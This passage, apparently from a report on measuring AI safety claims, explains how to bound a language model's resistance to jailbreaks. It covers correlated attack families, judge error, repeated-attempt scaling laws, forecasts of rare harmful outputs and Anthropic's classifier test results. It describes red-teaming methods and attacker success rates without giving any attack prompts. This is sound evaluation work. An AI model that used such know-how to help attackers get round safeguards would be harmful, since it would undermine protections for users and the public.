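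*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) objects that this rarely holds in practice. In its experiments with two kinds of attack, success rates fell gradually as more characters changed, rather than dropping to zero. It therefore assumes only that an attack fails with at least a certain probability after k changes, and estimates that probability from data. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) proposes another such defence that can protect any language model, including those available only through a company's servers. But a guarantee that depends on how quickly known attacks stop working may not hold for a new attack that survives more changes.

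## What if results are correlated or misjudged?

The usual formulas are valid only if every attack is a separate piece of evidence and the judge is always right. In tests of language models, both conditions often fail. Treating related attacks as separate makes the company too confident, and the judge's mistakes can make the measured resistance rate too high or too low.

### Attacks that succeed or fail together

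Red teamers often begin with a few ideas and write many variants of each. An assistant that fails against one variant will probably fail against others, so the tenth variant adds less information than the first. Suppose the company's testers write 20 families of 10 variants, or 200 attacks in all. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two attacks from the same family. It is 0 if knowing one result doesn't help predict the other, and 1 if all the attacks in a family share the same result.

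If each result has variance v, the total of m independent results has variance mv. Correlation adds ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs in a family, which brings the variance to

mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of attacks by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent attacks that would carry as much information. With 10 variants per family and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 200 attacks carry about as much information as 36 independent ones.

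| 200 attacks, ρ = 0.5 | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 200 families of 1 | 1 | 200 |
| 100 families of 2 | 1.5 | 133 |
| 40 families of 5 | 3 | 67 |
| 20 families of 10 | 5.5 | 36 |
| 10 families of 20 | 10.5 | 19 |

A family of attacks can never provide more evidence than 1/ρ independent attacks. With ρ = 0.5, the company would learn less from even a thousand variants of one idea than from two unrelated attacks, so it should put its effort into new families.

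This correction is necessary when testers take whole families of attacks at a time, or when the company wants to generalise from its pool to ideas that aren't in it. If testers instead draw each attack separately at random from the pool, the results are independent evidence about *that pool*, even if it is full of near-copies.

### Running the same attack again

The company could also run each of its 100 attacks ten times and report 1,000 results, but these would be weaker evidence than results from 1,000 different attacks. In his paper on error bars, Miller splits the variance of an average score into the part that comes from the choice of questions and the part that comes from the model's varying answers to the same question. Rerunning the same attacks reduces only the second part.

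In his example, the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, which is the cut from asking three times as many questions once each. Reruns can help even less in a test of defences. If 5% of attacks always work and the rest never do, rerunning them doesn't reduce the variance.

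Repeated runs can still show whether a recorded breach is reproducible. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attack methods on five language models, with two versions of a safety classifier as judges. They first counted an attack as successful after one harmful verdict, as most studies do, and then only after ten harmful verdicts in a row. The stricter rule lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they compared. One method's success rate fell from 96% to 80%.

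The cause was randomness in the judge. When the researchers set the judge's temperature (which controls how random its output is) to zero, the rate didn't fall. In their example, seven of ten responses are clearly harmful and three are borderline, with a 50% chance of a harmful verdict each time they are judged. A single round of judging can then give a rate from 70% to 100%, with an average of 85%. A borderline response has less than a 0.1% chance of ten harmful verdicts in a row, so the stricter rule gives almost exactly 70%.

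The size of these drops is uncertain, because the paper gives its sample as 1,000 prompts in one place and 10 in another. If the sample was 10, one changed verdict would move the rate by 10 percentage points. The ranking of the attack methods stayed the same under both rules.

A developer shouldn't adopt the ten-verdict rule to support a resistance claim. The rule removes false alarms, but it also discards real breaches, which makes the system look safer than it is. If a judge has an independent 90% chance of recognising a real breach each time, it will recognise the breach ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

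### Allowing for families in the calculation

For related questions, Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*. The formula starts with the square of the ordinary standard error. For every pair of results in the same family, it adds the product of their deviations from the overall average, divided by n². If results in a family tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

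Suppose the company finds 10 breaches in its 200 attacks. The ordinary standard error is 1.5 percentage points, regardless of which attack families the breaches are in. If all 10 are in one family, the clustered standard error is 4.9 points, and the 95% lower bound from the normal approximation falls from 92.5% to 87.0%. If 10 different families have one breach each, the clustered error is only 1.1 points.

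Miller found that clustered standard errors were much larger than ordinary ones in real evaluations of Anthropic's models. One benchmark asks each of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, much like testing ten variants of each attack. Its clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. This implies a correlation of about 0.28 within each group of translations, and an effective sample size of about 700 instead of 2,500. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, the ratio was just over 3.

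Bowyer and colleagues tested this remedy in a simulation. They generated tests of 10, 30, 100 and 300 questions, with the questions in groups of five. Each simulated model had an overall success rate, and its rate on each group varied randomly around that figure. The size of this variation also differed between simulations. They measured coverage as in their other simulations. Methods that ignored the groups, including Wilson and Clopper-Pearson, did badly. The clustered standard errors also fell short in small tests. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups kept its stated coverage at every test size.

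That method had an advantage because it assumed the same model that had generated the data. The result is still a warning to a company with 20 families. Clustered standard errors are estimated from differences between families, and 20 families with a few breaches provide very little data for that estimate. With no breaches, the clustered standard error is zero, like the ordinary one.

A clean test also contains no information about ρ, so the company has to take a value from earlier tests or assume a cautious one. The choice greatly affects the 95% lower bound, which the table gives for 200 attacks without a breach.

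| Treatment of 20 clean families of 10 | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 200 independent attacks | 98.5% |
| Bowyer and colleagues' model of groups, with ρ = 0.5 | 95.0% |
| 36 independent attacks, from the design effect | 92.0% |
| 20 results, one for each family | 86.1% |

The second and third rows use the same assumed correlation but differ by three points. The design effect is exact for variances, but the chance of a clean test also depends on how breaches cluster within families.

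The last row needs no value for ρ. The company counts a family as breached if any of its variants succeeds, then calculates a Clopper-Pearson bound on the share of families with no breaches. If the families are the same size, the resistance rate for single attacks is at least this share. The method requires only that the testers choose the families independently. To claim 95% resistance, they would need 59 families with no breaches, and breaches in even a few different families would make the bound too low to be useful.

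### How a clean test can lower credence

An assessor may not know whether the results are independent. Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao wrote two papers in 2022 that include this doubt in conservative Bayesian inference, the method that reports the lowest credence consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs. In their model, a system has a failure rate and a probability that one failure is followed directly by another. If the two are equal, the results are independent. If the second is higher, failures and successes come in runs, and in the extreme case the first result determines all the others.

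Clean tests are ambiguous in the extreme case of correlation, where the first result determines the rest. If the attack success rate is 5%, the chance of a clean test is then 95%, whether it has 10 attacks or 10,000.

Take the earlier assessor with a 50% belief that the rate is at most 1%, who wants to claim that it is at most 5%. Suppose she also gives a 5% probability to positive dependence, meaning that results come in runs. The worst case puts this 5% on a system with a rate just above 5%, whose results are all the same. After n clean attacks, her guaranteed credence is

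0.5 × 0.99ⁿ / (0.5 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.95ⁿ)

| Clean attacks | Credence if results are independent | Credence with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69.5% | 66.2% |
| 59 | 91.9% | 79.9% |
| 72 | 95.1% | 80.5% |
| 200 | 99.97% | 58.5% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 6.5% |

At first, clean results count mainly against weak systems with independent results, so her credence that the system is good rises. After about 72 attacks, those weak systems are nearly ruled out. The main possibilities left are a good system with a 1% attack success rate and a weak one whose results are all the same. The weak system would resist 500 attacks in a row 95% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the good one, so a very long clean run suggests that something is wrong with the test.

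*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* gives two possible explanations of this kind: the test cases may be unrepresentatively easy, or the judge may be missing failures. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, any doubt about positive dependence eventually brings the guaranteed credence to zero. For three assessors with different complete priors, each with a 5% doubt about positive dependence, credence stays close to the ordinary Bayesian figure at first, then peaks and declines. Doubt about negative dependence, where failures and successes tend to alternate, has no visible effect on a clean test.

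The follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), finds that the assessor's credence does not fall to zero if she believes the failure rate may be exactly zero, because a perfect system would produce a clean run of any length. If the 50% belief in the example had been in a failure rate of zero, her credence would level off at 91.3%.

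The follow-up also shows that an assessor can eventually be more confident after a few failures than after none. In an example about self-driving cars, the assessor wants to show that fatal accidents occur less than once in 100 million miles. An isolated failure among many successes disproves the theory that all results are the same, so further successes can count in the car's favour again. Salako and Zhao had to assume a tiny minimum failure rate to get this result, and each failure still greatly increases the number of miles required, especially when failures are consecutive.

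The model links only consecutive results and assumes that the link stays the same throughout the test. It describes a fault in the testing equipment better than families of attacks. Few assessors would believe the worst case, but the company can address it by running the same attacks on a copy of the assistant without its defences. If the judge records many breaches there, a broken judge or a faulty connection is a much less likely explanation for the clean result.

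### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can miss a breach or raise a false alarm. Its *true-positive rate*, T, is the share of real breaches that it flags, and its *false-positive rate*, F, is the share of failed attacks that it flags by mistake. If the true attack success rate is p, the judge will on average flag a share of attacks equal to

q = p × T + (1 − p) × F

Solving for p gives the correction:

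p = (q − F) / (T − F)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. The formula fails if T equals F, because the judge then flags breaches and failed attacks equally often and its verdicts carry no information.

Chouldechova and colleagues use the first equation to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems appear to differ. Both systems have a true attack success rate of 50%. On the first system's responses, the judge has a true-positive rate of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16%, so it flags 46% of attacks as successful. On the second system's responses, the rates are 90% and 30%, so it flags 60%. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, so checking its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

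In one study, two judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Another study found that some attacks cause models to produce confused or invented answers, which commonly used judges count as successful attacks.

If the judge misses 20% of breaches and raises no false alarms, T is 0.8 and F is zero, so an observed upper bound of 5% on the attack success rate becomes 5% / 0.8, or 6.25%. The company can then claim only 93.75% resistance. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) makes the same adjustment in the other direction. It converts the failure rate that the tester will accept into a limit on the rate at which the judge flags failures. In this example, an acceptable failure rate of 5% becomes a flag limit of 4%, so the company needs 74 attacks without a flag instead of 59.

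False alarms make a system look weaker than it is, and they can outnumber correct flags when real breaches are rare. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge flags 90% of successful attacks (T) and 5% of failed ones (F). It then flags 5.85% of all attacks, and about 85% of those flags are false. A person can check the flags quickly because there are few of them. Finding missed breaches is harder because the reviewer has to read the responses that the judge passed.

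*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects for false alarms by multiplying the reported attack success rate by the share of flagged responses that are real breaches. In one comparison, the attack method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after this correction. That method produces many responses and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them, so there are many chances for a false alarm. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first. Its correction doesn't account for missed breaches, so a company claiming resistance would also need to divide by T.

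### Testing the judge

The company also has to estimate T and F, usually from a *calibration set*, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that evaluations usually leave out the uncertainty in these estimates, and proposes intervals that combine it with the uncertainty from the main test.

The size of the calibration set can matter as much as the size of the main test. If the company estimated the earlier judge's rates, T = 90% and F = 5%, from 50 real breaches and 200 failed attacks, then after a main test of 1,000 attacks the corrected attack success rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, when the true rate is only 1%. Even with unlimited attacks in the main test, the standard error would be 1.8 points, nearly all from uncertainty about F.

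A company that only wants a lower bound on resistance can avoid this problem by ignoring false alarms, which means setting F to zero. This can only raise the corrected attack success rate, so the claim remains cautious. The company then needs an upper bound on q and a lower bound on T. For 95% confidence overall, it can allow each bound a 2.5% risk of error.

Suppose the judge flags none of 100 attacks. The 97.5% upper bound on q is then 3.6%. In the calibration set, the judge caught 40 of 50 real breaches, so the 97.5% lower bound on T is 66%. Dividing 3.6% by 66% gives an upper bound of 5.5% on the attack success rate, or 94.5% resistance. With a perfect judge, the same test would have supported a claim of 97.0% resistance. If the judge had caught 4 of 5 breaches, its observed rate would still be 80%, but the lower bound on T would be only 28% and the company could claim just 87% resistance.

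Real breaches are hard to collect from a strong system. At a 5% attack success rate, a random sample of 100 responses contains about five breaches. The company could collect more from an older or weaker model, but the judge may make different mistakes on that model's responses, as in the example with rates of 46% and 60%. Breaches from the current system are better evidence, even if the testers have to look for them deliberately. These breaches should also cover the kinds of attack in the main test, because a judge that recognises one kind may miss another.

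Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured how much judges vary by attack type. They used Garak, a popular program that runs standard attacks on language models, to test three models in 25 attack categories. They ran each scan three times, with up to 100 prompts per category, and collected about 23,000 responses. They had the same responses judged by a language model and by Garak's own judges, which mostly look for fixed words or patterns.

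Garak's judges and a language model disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. A second language model then checked the responses in those 22 categories to find out which was more accurate. On average, it agreed with Garak's judges 72% of the time and with the first language model 89% of the time, but agreement varied widely between categories.

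| Attack category in Garak | Garak's own judge | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Encoding | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Snowball | 99.0% | 99.3% |

Garak's judges did better in four categories, including Leak Replay. A majority vote among three language models gave 88% agreement overall, slightly worse than the best of the three alone.

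Erez and colleagues account for this error by extending the attack success rate in both directions by one minus the judge's accuracy in that category. If the judge agrees with the verifier on 90% of responses, a rate of 30% becomes a range from 20% to 40%. Some of the rates they report could move by as much as 33 points either way. The range is a sound worst case for the responses tested, because if two judges disagree on 10% of responses, their rates can't differ by more than 10 points. But it has no confidence level and doesn't account for chance in which attacks were drawn. It also treats missed breaches and false alarms alike, so it is usually much wider than necessary.

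The range also doesn't account for the verifier's mistakes. In a check of 200 responses, the verifier agreed with the paper's first author 93% of the time, with 10 false alarms and 4 missed breaches. A 7% error rate is tolerable when half of all attacks succeed, but it is larger than the 5% attack success rate that a claim of 95% resistance allows.

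## What happens when an attacker can try many times?

A resistance rate of 95% describes single attempts, but an attacker who fails can usually try again and needs only one success. If every attempt independently has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one breach in N attempts is

1 − 0.95ᴺ

This passes 50% at 14 attempts and 95% at 59. The company's shortest test had 59 attacks for the same reason.

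Now suppose that each attacker has one *goal*, such as a particular piece of forbidden information, and that attempts always succeed for 5% of goals and never for the rest. Retrying doesn't help, so the attack success rate is still 5% after a thousand attempts per goal.

Both systems resist 95% of attacks, so a tester needs at least two attempts per goal to distinguish them. Among 1,000 goals, the tester should expect both attempts to succeed for 2 or 3 goals if every attempt has the same 5% chance, and for 50 if attacks always succeed on 5% of goals. Rerunning attacks does little to improve the estimate of the average success rate, but it shows how much an attacker gains by persisting.

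### What a per-attempt bound guarantees

If the average success rate per attempt is p, the attack success rate after N attempts is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. It reaches this limit when every goal has the same chance of success. If the chances are uneven, the attacker wastes attempts on goals that are nearly impossible, and the rate is lower. The limit requires only that repeated attempts at the same goal are independent and that each goal's chance stays the same from one attempt to the next.

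A company that has shown at least 95% resistance per attempt can claim, with the same confidence, at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, resistance to attackers who try ten times. For 100 attempts, it can claim only about 0.6%.

To claim 95% resistance to 100 attempts with 95% confidence, the company could run 5,841 independent single attacks, all of which must fail. It could instead run 59 campaigns, each with 100 attempts at one randomly drawn goal, and none may end in a breach. That takes almost the same number of attempts, 5,900. But suppose attempts always succeed for 1% of goals and never for the rest. The system then resists 99% of attackers however long they persist, and it passes the campaign test 55% of the time but practically never passes the single-attack test. The attempts within a campaign also don't have to be independent, as with Yeon and colleagues' ten-round trials.

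Campaigns need more attempts when attackers have a lot of time. Running 59 campaigns of 10,000 attempts each takes 590,000 attempts, so developers would like to predict the result from a smaller test.

### Goals of varying difficulty

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the Feng and Liu who wrote *PROSAC*) proposes a method called SABER for such predictions. SABER assumes that each goal has its own fixed chance of success, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, the family of curves also used for the priors. Here the curve describes real differences between goals instead of an assessor's uncertainty about one rate.

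With a Beta(a, b) distribution, the expected share of goals that remain unbreached after N attempts is

[Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + N) / Γ(a + b + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N, this is close to a constant times N⁻ᵃ, which is a *power law*.

Beta(0.2, 3.8) has an average of 0.2/4, or 5%, but half of the goals have a success chance below about 0.6%, and about 8% have a chance above 20%. The table compares the share of goals breached under this distribution with the share breached in the two extreme cases.

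| Attempts per goal | Every goal has a 5% chance | Beta(0.2, 3.8) | 5% of goals always succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 24% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 49% | 5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 68% | 5% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 80% | 5% |

Attackers achieve the easy goals first, so later attempts achieve less. In the power-law range with a = 0.2, making ten times as many attempts leaves 10⁻⁰·², or 63%, of the remaining goals unbreached. When many goals have a near-zero chance of being breached on each attempt, a is small and further attempts gain little.

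These figures apply to an attacker who sticks to one goal. If he would accept any goal and picks a new one at random for each attempt, Feng and colleagues show that only the average chance of success matters. With an average of 5%, he has a 99.4% chance of a breach within 100 attempts in all three columns. The same applies to a company worried about any breach by any user.

Ranking attacks by their per-attempt success rates can also put them in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method in the study succeeded on about 27% of first attempts and another on about 15%, according to the fitted curves. The second method had overtaken the first by 15 attempts per goal, and after 1,000 attempts it had breached 93% of goals, compared with 75% for the first.

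### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They combined three automated attack methods, two models and two judges into 12 settings. For each request in each setting they collected 10,000 attempts, which gave them an accurate success rate for up to 1,000 attempts. They then tried to predict the rate at 1,000 using only 100 attempts per request. The main version of SABER estimates a from the number of successes for each request, and starts from the measured share of requests that are unbreached after n attempts:

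unbreached after N = unbreached after n × (n/N)ᵃ

The baseline treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate. It therefore gave a request that failed in all 100 attempts no chance of ever succeeding, although a request with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt would fail all 100 about 90% of the time.

The baseline's predictions were off by 12.04 percentage points on average and SABER's by 1.66. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the abstract and the average of the 12 reported errors both give 1.66.) In one setting, where the true rate was 92.6%, the baseline predicted 77.2% and SABER 89.4%.

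SABER is clearly better than the baseline, but a company should be careful about using it to support a resistance claim. It underestimated the risk in 9 of the 12 settings, in the worst case predicting 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to do this. All the systems they tested were also weak by the standards of such a claim, with between 72% and 100% of requests breached after 1,000 attempts. The study therefore doesn't show how well SABER works for a system that still resists most goals after that many attempts.

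The Beta distribution also has to fit the data, and it passed a statistical test of fit in 9 of the 12 settings. Such a test mostly checks the fit for goals where some attempts succeeded, but predictions for very large N depend on goals where none did. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which some goals can never be achieved, so the attack success rate levels off below 100%. But 100 failed attempts aren't enough to tell an impossible goal from one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt, which an attacker would probably achieve within 10,000 attempts.

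### How wide the error bars should be

Feng and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for the prediction by using a higher and a lower value of a. Suppose the company tries 159 goals 100 times each, and 80 of the goals, or 50.3%, remain unbreached. The company estimates that a is 0.2. Feng and colleagues' formula gives this estimate a standard error of about 0.03.

At 10,000 attempts, the predicted unbreached share of goals is 50.3% × (1/100)⁰·², or 20%. Replacing the exponent 0.2 with its one-sided 95% upper bound, 0.249, lowers the share to 16%. This calculation treats the 50.3% as exact, but that figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points if the 159 goals are a random sample from a larger population. Allowing a 2.5% risk of error in each of the two estimates reduces the lower bound to about 13%.

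Predicting how long an attacker needs is much harder. If half the goals are unbreached after 100 attempts, the number of attempts per goal needed to breach 95% of them is

100 × 10^(1/a)

This comes to 10 million attempts if a is 0.2, but only 1 million if it is 0.25, and more than 460 million if it is 0.15. All three values of a are within two standard errors of the estimate. A company shouldn't tell a customer that attackers would need 10 million attempts without adding that 1 million is also plausible.

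Testing more goals improves the estimate more than making more attempts at each goal. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 total attempts, their estimate of *a* was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals. When they gave SABER only 80 of the 159 HarmBench requests, its average error rose from 1.7 points to 2.1, and with 40 requests it rose to 2.9.

### Does the power law hold?

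Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the growth doesn't follow a fixed power law. In his model, the logarithm of a goal's success chance roughly follows a bell curve. This distribution has fewer almost impossible goals than a Beta distribution, so an attacker who persists for long enough does better than SABER predicts.

He fitted both models to the results of up to 100 attempts on each of 400 harmful prompts, then compared their predictions with a separate run of 10,000 attempts. The targets were two small open models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The exponent a, which SABER treats as fixed, rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Beyond the range used for fitting, SABER's predictions of the unbreached share were typically off by a factor of 1.7 for the smaller model and almost 2 for the larger one, while his model's predictions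 were off by a factor of about 1.2 for both. For the smaller model, this made little practical difference, because the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, by which time less than 0.1% of goals should have remained unbreached.

In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that prompt injection, in which the attacker inserts misleading instructions into the model's input, can change the growth in success rate over repeated attempts from slow polynomial to exponential. A curve fitted to attempts without injection would then greatly underestimate the attacker's success rate with it.

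Biroli suspects that an apparent switch to exponential growth can come from using too few prompts. In a set of 400, one prompt is the hardest. Once attackers have breached nearly all the others, the unbreached share depends on that prompt alone and falls by the same factor with each further attempt. When he repeated the calculation with random subsets of his prompts, the switch came later for larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. But he tested only random alterations of prompts, so his results don't show that Halder and colleagues were wrong about injection. Either way, the last part of a measured curve may reflect the hardest prompt in the benchmark more than the system.

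False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a perfect system has a 63% chance of at least one recorded breach in 100 attempts. In Biroli's experiment, the main judge flagged 4.4% of responses, but a person who reviewed a sample of those flags considered only 14% correct. At that rate, about 3.8% of all responses were false alarms. If they were spread evenly, a perfect system would have a 98% chance of at least one recorded breach in 100 attempts. Biroli repeated the analysis with a stricter judge, and again counting only the responses that both judges flagged. His model still predicted better than SABER, but the absolute success rates depended heavily on the judge.

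### The most dangerous prompt in a large deployment

Developers also need to know what will happen when many people send different prompts. A released model may receive billions of prompts a day, and even a very rare weakness will then cause some breaches. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate this risk from a few hundred prompts, even when none of those prompts caused a breach.

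The starting point is a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to that exact prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate this by sampling many responses. If the behaviour is producing one specific sentence, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

Most of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues therefore study the level that only 1 in n prompts exceeds, which is a reasonable forecast of the highest value among n prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts gives a rough estimate of this level for n up to 1,000. For larger n, they use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a flood that happens once in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow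 one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, applies to the score

−ln(−ln p)

where p is the elicitation probability. If they are right, then for the highest scores there is a straight-line relationship between the score and the logarithm of n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

A simplified example with two points shows what the line implies. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and the highest is 10⁻⁴. Going from the top 1 in 100 prompts to the top 1 in 1,000 shrinks the exponent from −6 to −4, or by a third. If every further tenfold increase in prompts also shrinks it by a third, it reaches −2.67 for 10,000 prompts and −1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then succeed about once in 60 tries, compared with once in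 10,000 for the worst prompt in the test.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these as the test and between 10,000 and 90,000 others as the deployment, and repeated this for four Anthropic models. For comparison, they also forecast with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts instead of a line to the ten highest.

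The new method's forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives only the 86% figure, for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The new method errs on the cautious side more often, underestimating the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

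However, some of the misses must have been very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of forecasts missed by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The log-normal method's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude.

Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but excludes harmful answers that are worded differently. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 prompts, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

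They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response when each prompt in the deployment gets one response. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, this chance is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of getting at least one harmful response can be close to 100% even if each prompt is very unlikely to produce one. For instance, if each of 100,000 prompts independently has a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 99%.

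### Turning a forecast into a credence

Both methods assume that future attacks come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that attackers don't adjust an attempt after seeing why the last one failed. An attacker who adapts can do much better than either method forecasts. Both methods also depend on the part of the data with the least information. SABER relies on goals with success chances close to zero, and Jones and colleagues rely on just ten prompts, so a different random sample could move their line considerably. Their forecasts don't yet include uncertainty estimates, which they list as future work.

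A company can account for the uncertainty by using the method's record. Suppose it forecasts that the most dangerous of 90,000 prompts will have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, so the claim "at most 1 in 10,000" deserves about 66% credence. The claim "at most 1 in 1,000" is false only if the forecast was too low by more than a factor of ten. At most 28% of forecasts were that far too low, so this claim deserves at least 72% credence. If large misses were underestimates as often as forecasts in general, 34% of the time, the credence would be about 90%. These figures are reasonable only if the company's system and prompts resemble those in the experiments.

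An assessor who is unsure which curve to use can average over them. Suppose SABER's curve gives her 95% credence that at least 15% of goals will survive 10,000 attempts, and Biroli's gives her 20%. If she considers the two curves equally likely to be right, her credence should be about 58%. Testing more goals with 100 attempts each may not help her much if both curves fit those results well. She would learn more by running several thousand attempts at each of a random sample of the goals, because the curves' predictions differ at that number of attempts. She can also check each curve against results she already has, by fitting it to the first ten attempts at each goal and seeing how well it predicts the hundredth.

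Her doubt should grow the further she predicts beyond the data. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test, but they expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, which is only a little further along the line on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down. In summer, many lakes have a layer a few metres below the surface where the temperature drops suddenly, and measurements taken above that layer don't show the drop.

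## What do published resistance figures support?

Developers seldom publish results in the two-number form, but a reader can often calculate the missing number if the developer gives the counts. Some of Anthropic's published results allow this, and others don't. Most of these results concern *jailbreaks*, attacks that get a model to give answers its developer wants it to refuse.

### Thousands of automated prompts

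Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described filters that block text about making weapons in a model's inputs and outputs. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content, from which a language model generates training examples for the filters. The paper describes an automated test with 5,681 attacks of kinds that weren't in the training data. Anthropic's announcement of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), puts the number of prompts at 10,000 and the attack success rate at 4.4%, compared with 86% for the same model without the filters.

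The disagreement about the number of prompts barely affects the result. A rate of 4.4% means about 250 breaches in 5,681 attacks or 440 in 10,000, and the exact 95% lower bound on the resistance rate is 95.1% or 95.2%, respectively. Either way, the test supports "at least 95%" with 95% confidence for the population of attacks that the prompts came from. Sharma and colleagues drew 95% error bars from the normal approximation, which is fine with so many breaches.

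The prompts covered only ten questions, all about chemical weapons. If the result is applied to other questions, the prompts count as ten large families of related attacks. A correlation of only 0.05 within each family would make the 5,681 attacks equivalent to about 190 independent ones, and the bound would fall to about 92%. The researchers did remove prompts that failed even against a model without safety training, so crude attacks didn't inflate the result.

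They also set the filters' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms. If that dataset included the test prompts, the result is too favourable, but probably only slightly, because they adjusted just two thresholds on thousands of prompts.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers later filters of the same type. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested the filters it was preparing to release on about 10,000 prompts and reported that they blocked 99.7%, but gave no confidence interval. About 30 prompts got through, which gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 99.6% for the block rate. The true resistance rate may be higher, because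 a prompt that gets past the filters doesn't always produce a harmful answer.

However, the 10,000 prompts were altered versions of 25 biology questions. To support a claim about new questions, a tester can count each question as one result, as with families of attacks. The lower bound would then be 88.7% even if the filters had blocked every version of all 25 questions. If all 30 or so failures came from a single question, the bound would be 82.4%, and it would be lower still if they came from several.

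The same filters blocked 64.6% of one public set of biology questions, 72.3% of another and 100% of the material from an internal study of attack planning. Anthropic didn't expect the filters to block everything in the public sets, which exclude the most dangerous questions.

Anthropic also tested the new filters on attacks from its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It used only attacks that had drawn detailed answers, and the filters blocked 98.3% of them. The report doesn't give the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate a lower bound on the block rate. The 95% lower bound would be 92.3% if one of 60 attacks got through, and 97.5% if 17 of 1,000 did.

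### No universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours

The best-known result from Sharma and colleagues is that more than 3,000 estimated hours of red teaming produced no *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. About 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. They submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

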